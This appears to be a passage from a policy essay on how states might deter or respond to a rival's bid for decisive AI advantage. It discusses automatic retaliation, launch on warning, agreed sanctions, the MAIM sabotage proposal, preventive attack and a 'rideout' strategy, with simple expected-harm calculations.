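The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was a real but more limited device. By most accounts, Soviet leaders would have switched it on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later said it also gave leaders a reason to wait during an alarm, because retaliation would still be possible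 if they died. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a threat.

North Korea announced its version in a law it passed in September 2022. The law requires an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. South Korea had made plans to kill the North's leaders in a war, and the law was meant to convince it that this would not prevent retaliation. Outsiders can't tell whether North Korea has a machine that would launch the strike or has only given orders to its officers.

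Both arrangements deal with cases where a country's leaders are killed or cut off. They would not help if the rival with the AI advantage destroyed or intercepted the missiles. That rival might also interfere with the sensors or the final orders. As one protection, Fearon suggests programming missiles before launch so that they need no further contact, but he calls this dangerous.

An automatic system also needs an event it can detect. Perimeter was designed to respond to nuclear explosions, but a country might win the AI race without causing any. China could not build a machine that fired when the United States reached superintelligence, because nobody has defined a threshold that a sensor could measure. Governments would also be very unlikely to let a machine start a nuclear war based on an estimate of what a rival's software can do.

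The risk of an accident accumulates for as long as an automatic retaliation system is running. Suppose the system lowers the chance of an American bid over ten years from 30% to 10%, and a successful bid would do China 100 units of harm. The system then prevents 20 units of harm on average. If it also has a 1% chance each year of starting a 400-unit nuclear war by mistake, the chance over ten years is about 9.6%, which adds 38 units of expected harm, so China would be better off without it. The system would benefit China only if its yearly accident rate were below about 0.5%, and nobody could measure a rate that low for a system that had never fired.

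### Launch on warning

Launch on warning leaves the decision to people but gives them only minutes to make it. It could save China's land-based missiles from an American strike, but it would not help them get past American defences. It also would not help China punish the United States for winning without missiles, such as by gradually taking over China's export markets.

In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported the warning as a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered it.

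A rival's lead in AI could make such mistakes more likely even if the equipment stayed the same. Suppose China's warning satellites fail for innocent reasons once every five years on average, and a real American attack would always begin by disabling them. If Chinese leaders put the chance of an attack at 1% a year, they should see about a 1 in 21 chance that any given failure is the start of an attack. If their fear of American AI raises their estimate to 10% a year, that chance rises to 1 in 3. Leaders who might lose their missiles within half an hour could find a risk that high hard to ignore.

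### Penalties agreed in advance

Governments can also commit themselves to economic penalties. Mueller, who discusses how to deter attacks on AI projects, notes that leaders can make public promises they would suffer politically for breaking, or announce exactly what will trigger a response. But being that precise means giving up the ambiguity that France relies on. Leaders also dislike losing their freedom to act, and in the past decade both American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

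Laws can help ensure that punishment begins, but a legislature can usually repeal a penalty it has enacted. Under the Glenn Amendment, the United States imposed sanctions on India within two days of India's first nuclear test of 1998, but Congress began to loosen them within weeks.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a stronger mechanism, called "snapback". If a participating government complained that Iran had seriously broken its promises, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Any one permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to protect Iran. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

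A snapback clause in an AI treaty could stop the United States or China from vetoing sanctions against itself. But the winner could still pay other countries not to enforce them, and its own need for imports might be shrinking. So even if the sanctions were legally certain, the harm they did would be as uncertain as before. The clause's main advantage is that governments can lift sanctions they imposed by mistake.

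Some penalties need no commitment because, as Mueller points out, retaliation is sometimes in the punisher's own interest once the other side has acted. If China feared an American military built on superintelligence, it would have good reason to stop selling gallium to American weapons makers, whether or not it had threatened to. Such threats are the most believable, but they tend to cover only the few goods the winner needs for its armed forces.

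### Penalties for the attempt

China and its partners could instead impose their penalties when the United States began its bid, while they still had their missiles and trade. They would also have something to gain from acting then, because they could offer to lift the penalties if the United States stopped.

To make punishment certain, a state would have to detect its rival's attempt. Delaney thinks American AI projects are probably not secure enough to prevent China from following their technical progress. MIRI is more doubtful that states would recognise an intelligence recursion in time, and recommends placing the red line much earlier, when a state makes advanced chips or gathers many chips in data centres. Outsiders can see these activities more easily. But many useful AI projects would cross this line too, so governments would have to delay some of AI's benefits.

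Unlike a late penalty, an early one also deters less as the bid nears success, which is when rivals are most anxious to stop it. Suppose a bid takes three years and is certain to bring a prize worth 100 units, and sanctions do 40 units of harm in each year of the attempt. At the start, the government expects 120 units of harm and stays out. But if it goes ahead anyway, perhaps because it doubts the threat, by the start of the third year it faces only 40 more units of harm and does better to finish.

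The punishers could keep making the sanctions harsher, but by the third year they would need to threaten more than 100 units of harm in that year alone. Otherwise, they would have to make the project fail.

### From punishment to sabotage

Anticipating the moment of success gives each side a reason to act earlier. If China expects to lose its ability to punish the United States in 2030, it has to act before then. American leaders who foresee this may hurry or hide their project, and China may respond by acting even sooner. Miles Brundage, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state that believes a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent may feel an "imperative to strike first".

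Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal to deter bids for decisive AI advantage with threats of sabotage, follows from this logic. In their September 2025 defence of it, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the danger comes from the race itself, because states would be tempted to attack a rival's project even if no one had proposed a framework for doing so. A country such as Russia, with little advanced AI of its own, might choose open war if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their best models. MAIM is meant to make this less chaotic by having states tell each other which projects alarm them and respond in steps, so that the other side has a chance to back down.

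Hendrycks and Khoja also claim that MAIM avoids several problems of retaliation. Sabotage happens before the rival succeeds, so it doesn't depend on forces that survive a defeat. It can discourage a project even if the victim never learns who was responsible. They regard it as self-defence, because the state bidding for total dominance is the aggressor, and compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

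They don't think the red line has to be exact either. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and rivals seem reluctant to test where that threshold lies. In their view, most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals enough time to respond.

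Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, give seven reasons why the threat of nuclear retaliation has been effective. A nuclear attack crosses a clear red line, can be seen in time to respond, and is easy to trace to a country. The forces needed to retaliate will probably survive the attack and reach their targets. Governments are unlikely to lose control of the weapons, and both sides understand all this. They find that MAIM lacks four of these conditions (the clear red line, the visibility, the easy tracing and the shared understanding) and that the other three are uncertain.

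Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this criticism judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation, which MAIM does not rely on. That is a fair answer to the concern about tracing an attack, since sabotage could slow a project without anyone claiming responsibility, but it doesn't address whether sabotage would work.

Wildeford and Delaney expect that a determined government could rebuild what it lost or continue elsewhere. MIRI reports that in two series of war games about advanced AI, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but continued, and MIRI's author had not yet seen sabotage halt AI development in any game. He admits that the sample is small, and players may behave differently from governments.

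A delay can still be useful. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work but loses four months of every year to sabotage. It would finish in three years instead of two. The extra year would give China time for quick repairs to its deterrent, such as decoys, but not for a new kind of submarine. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to delay superintelligence for only some years, until states can agree on verifiable limits. Sabotage that only caused delay might be enough if governments used the time to reach that agreement, although MIRI is right that such sabotage would not make a bid hopeless.

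A state may also lack the will to sabotage early, because it would be attacking a rival whose forces are all intact. Wildeford and Delaney think China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear war it had provoked. They suggest that the United States could instead promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, a strategy they call risky but not obviously riskier than badly coordinated MAIM. Such a commitment, like Schelling's example of an army burning the bridge behind it, works best when only one side makes it. If China had already committed itself to sabotage, each government would have promised to do something that the other had promised to punish.

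### When would leaders choose to attack?

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, study when a state would use force to stop a rival from overtaking it or to keep its own lead. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes their four variables: the size and nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway. Conflict here includes extreme demands the rival might make once it was stronger.

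The expected benefit of an attack is roughly the loss that leaders fear, multiplied by the chance that the rival would inflict it and by the chance that an attack would prevent it. An attack looks worthwhile if this benefit exceeds the expected loss from attacking. In the table below, the attacker loses 400 units in a nuclear war, and the chance that an attack causes one is 10% in every row except the last, where it is 25%.

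| What the leaders believe | Loss feared | Chance the rival inflicts it | Chance an attack prevents it | Expected benefit | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival will dominate them | 200 | 90% | 50% | 90 | 40 |
| The rival's lead will matter less | 80 | 90% | 50% | 36 | 40 |
| The rival will probably leave them alone | 200 | 30% | 50% | 30 | 40 |
| An attack would mostly cause delay | 200 | 90% | 20% | 36 | 40 |
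| An attack could easily lead to nuclear war | 200 | 90% | 50% | 90 | 100 |

Attacking is the better choice only in the first row, and changing any one belief would reverse that choice. This may help explain why Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They conclude that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Such a state might expect its attack to work better and bring fewer losses, since it would already have the stronger AI. China might therefore face an American attack on its AI projects after losing the race, just when it was supposed to punish the United States.

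Fear can still lead to the outcome in the table's first row. Mueller cites Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 out of strategic desperation and lost disastrously. He thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. The threat of retaliation in kind would not necessarily deter them because, as Mueller and his RAND colleagues put it, a losing state might be glad to trade its rook for its opponent's queen.

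Leaders' beliefs about AI therefore matter even if they are wrong. According to the passages that Clark quotes, an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. Clark sees an awkward choice for people who advise governments, because if they convince leaders that AI will transform the world, they may also convince them that a rival's project is worth attacking.

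### Preparing for a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards, instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the idea to AI. They consider an all-out race dangerous in itself when states believe the winner will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. They recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter any new military capabilities its adversaries get from AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever leads and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

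The fourth row of the table would change if the United States spread its AI work over many well-protected sites. An attack would then be less likely to stop the work, and China would have less reason to try one. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed and redundant data centres for much the same reason.

Their RAND colleague Michael Mazarr draws on the history of nuclear deterrence to reach a similar position in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that peace in the Cold War rested on each side's inability to disarm the other with a first strike, whereas MAIM depends on a standing threat to strike first. He fears that MAIM would encourage both sides to race, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. He would prefer the United States and China to watch each other closely, keep pace with each other in AI,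 preserve many different ways to retaliate and promise not to attack each other's AI projects.

Mazarr's case relies on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could impose its will. Hendrycks and Khoja reject that assumption as a basis for national security. The leading AI companies are planning for AI that does their research, and Hendrycks and Khoja think states can't just hope the companies are wrong about what it will achieve. If a rival did gain an overwhelming advantage, resilience might not save a state that had waited.

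This disagreement is hard to settle by argument, but a government that prepares to ride out a rival's lead may lose its independence if that lead proves decisive, while one that threatens to sabotage every serious project may start a war over a lead that would never have been decisive. Preparation has some value whichever forecast is right, because a state with many ways to retaliate would be harder to dominate whether the breakthrough was sudden or slow.

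If China expected enough of its missiles to survive and reach their targets, it would have less need for riskier commitments such as automatic retaliation or launch on warning. It could wait to see what the United States did with its AI lead. A deterrent that secure is hard to build in time, because new submarines take a decade, far longer than the months needed for a new AI model.

Changing what leaders expect from the race may be harder still. Mueller advises a country in the lead not to exaggerate the military power that AGI will bring, at least while its rival feels insecure. His advice is aimed at the American government, but he concedes that companies and individuals influence these expectations more than the government does, and they can attract investment by raising them.
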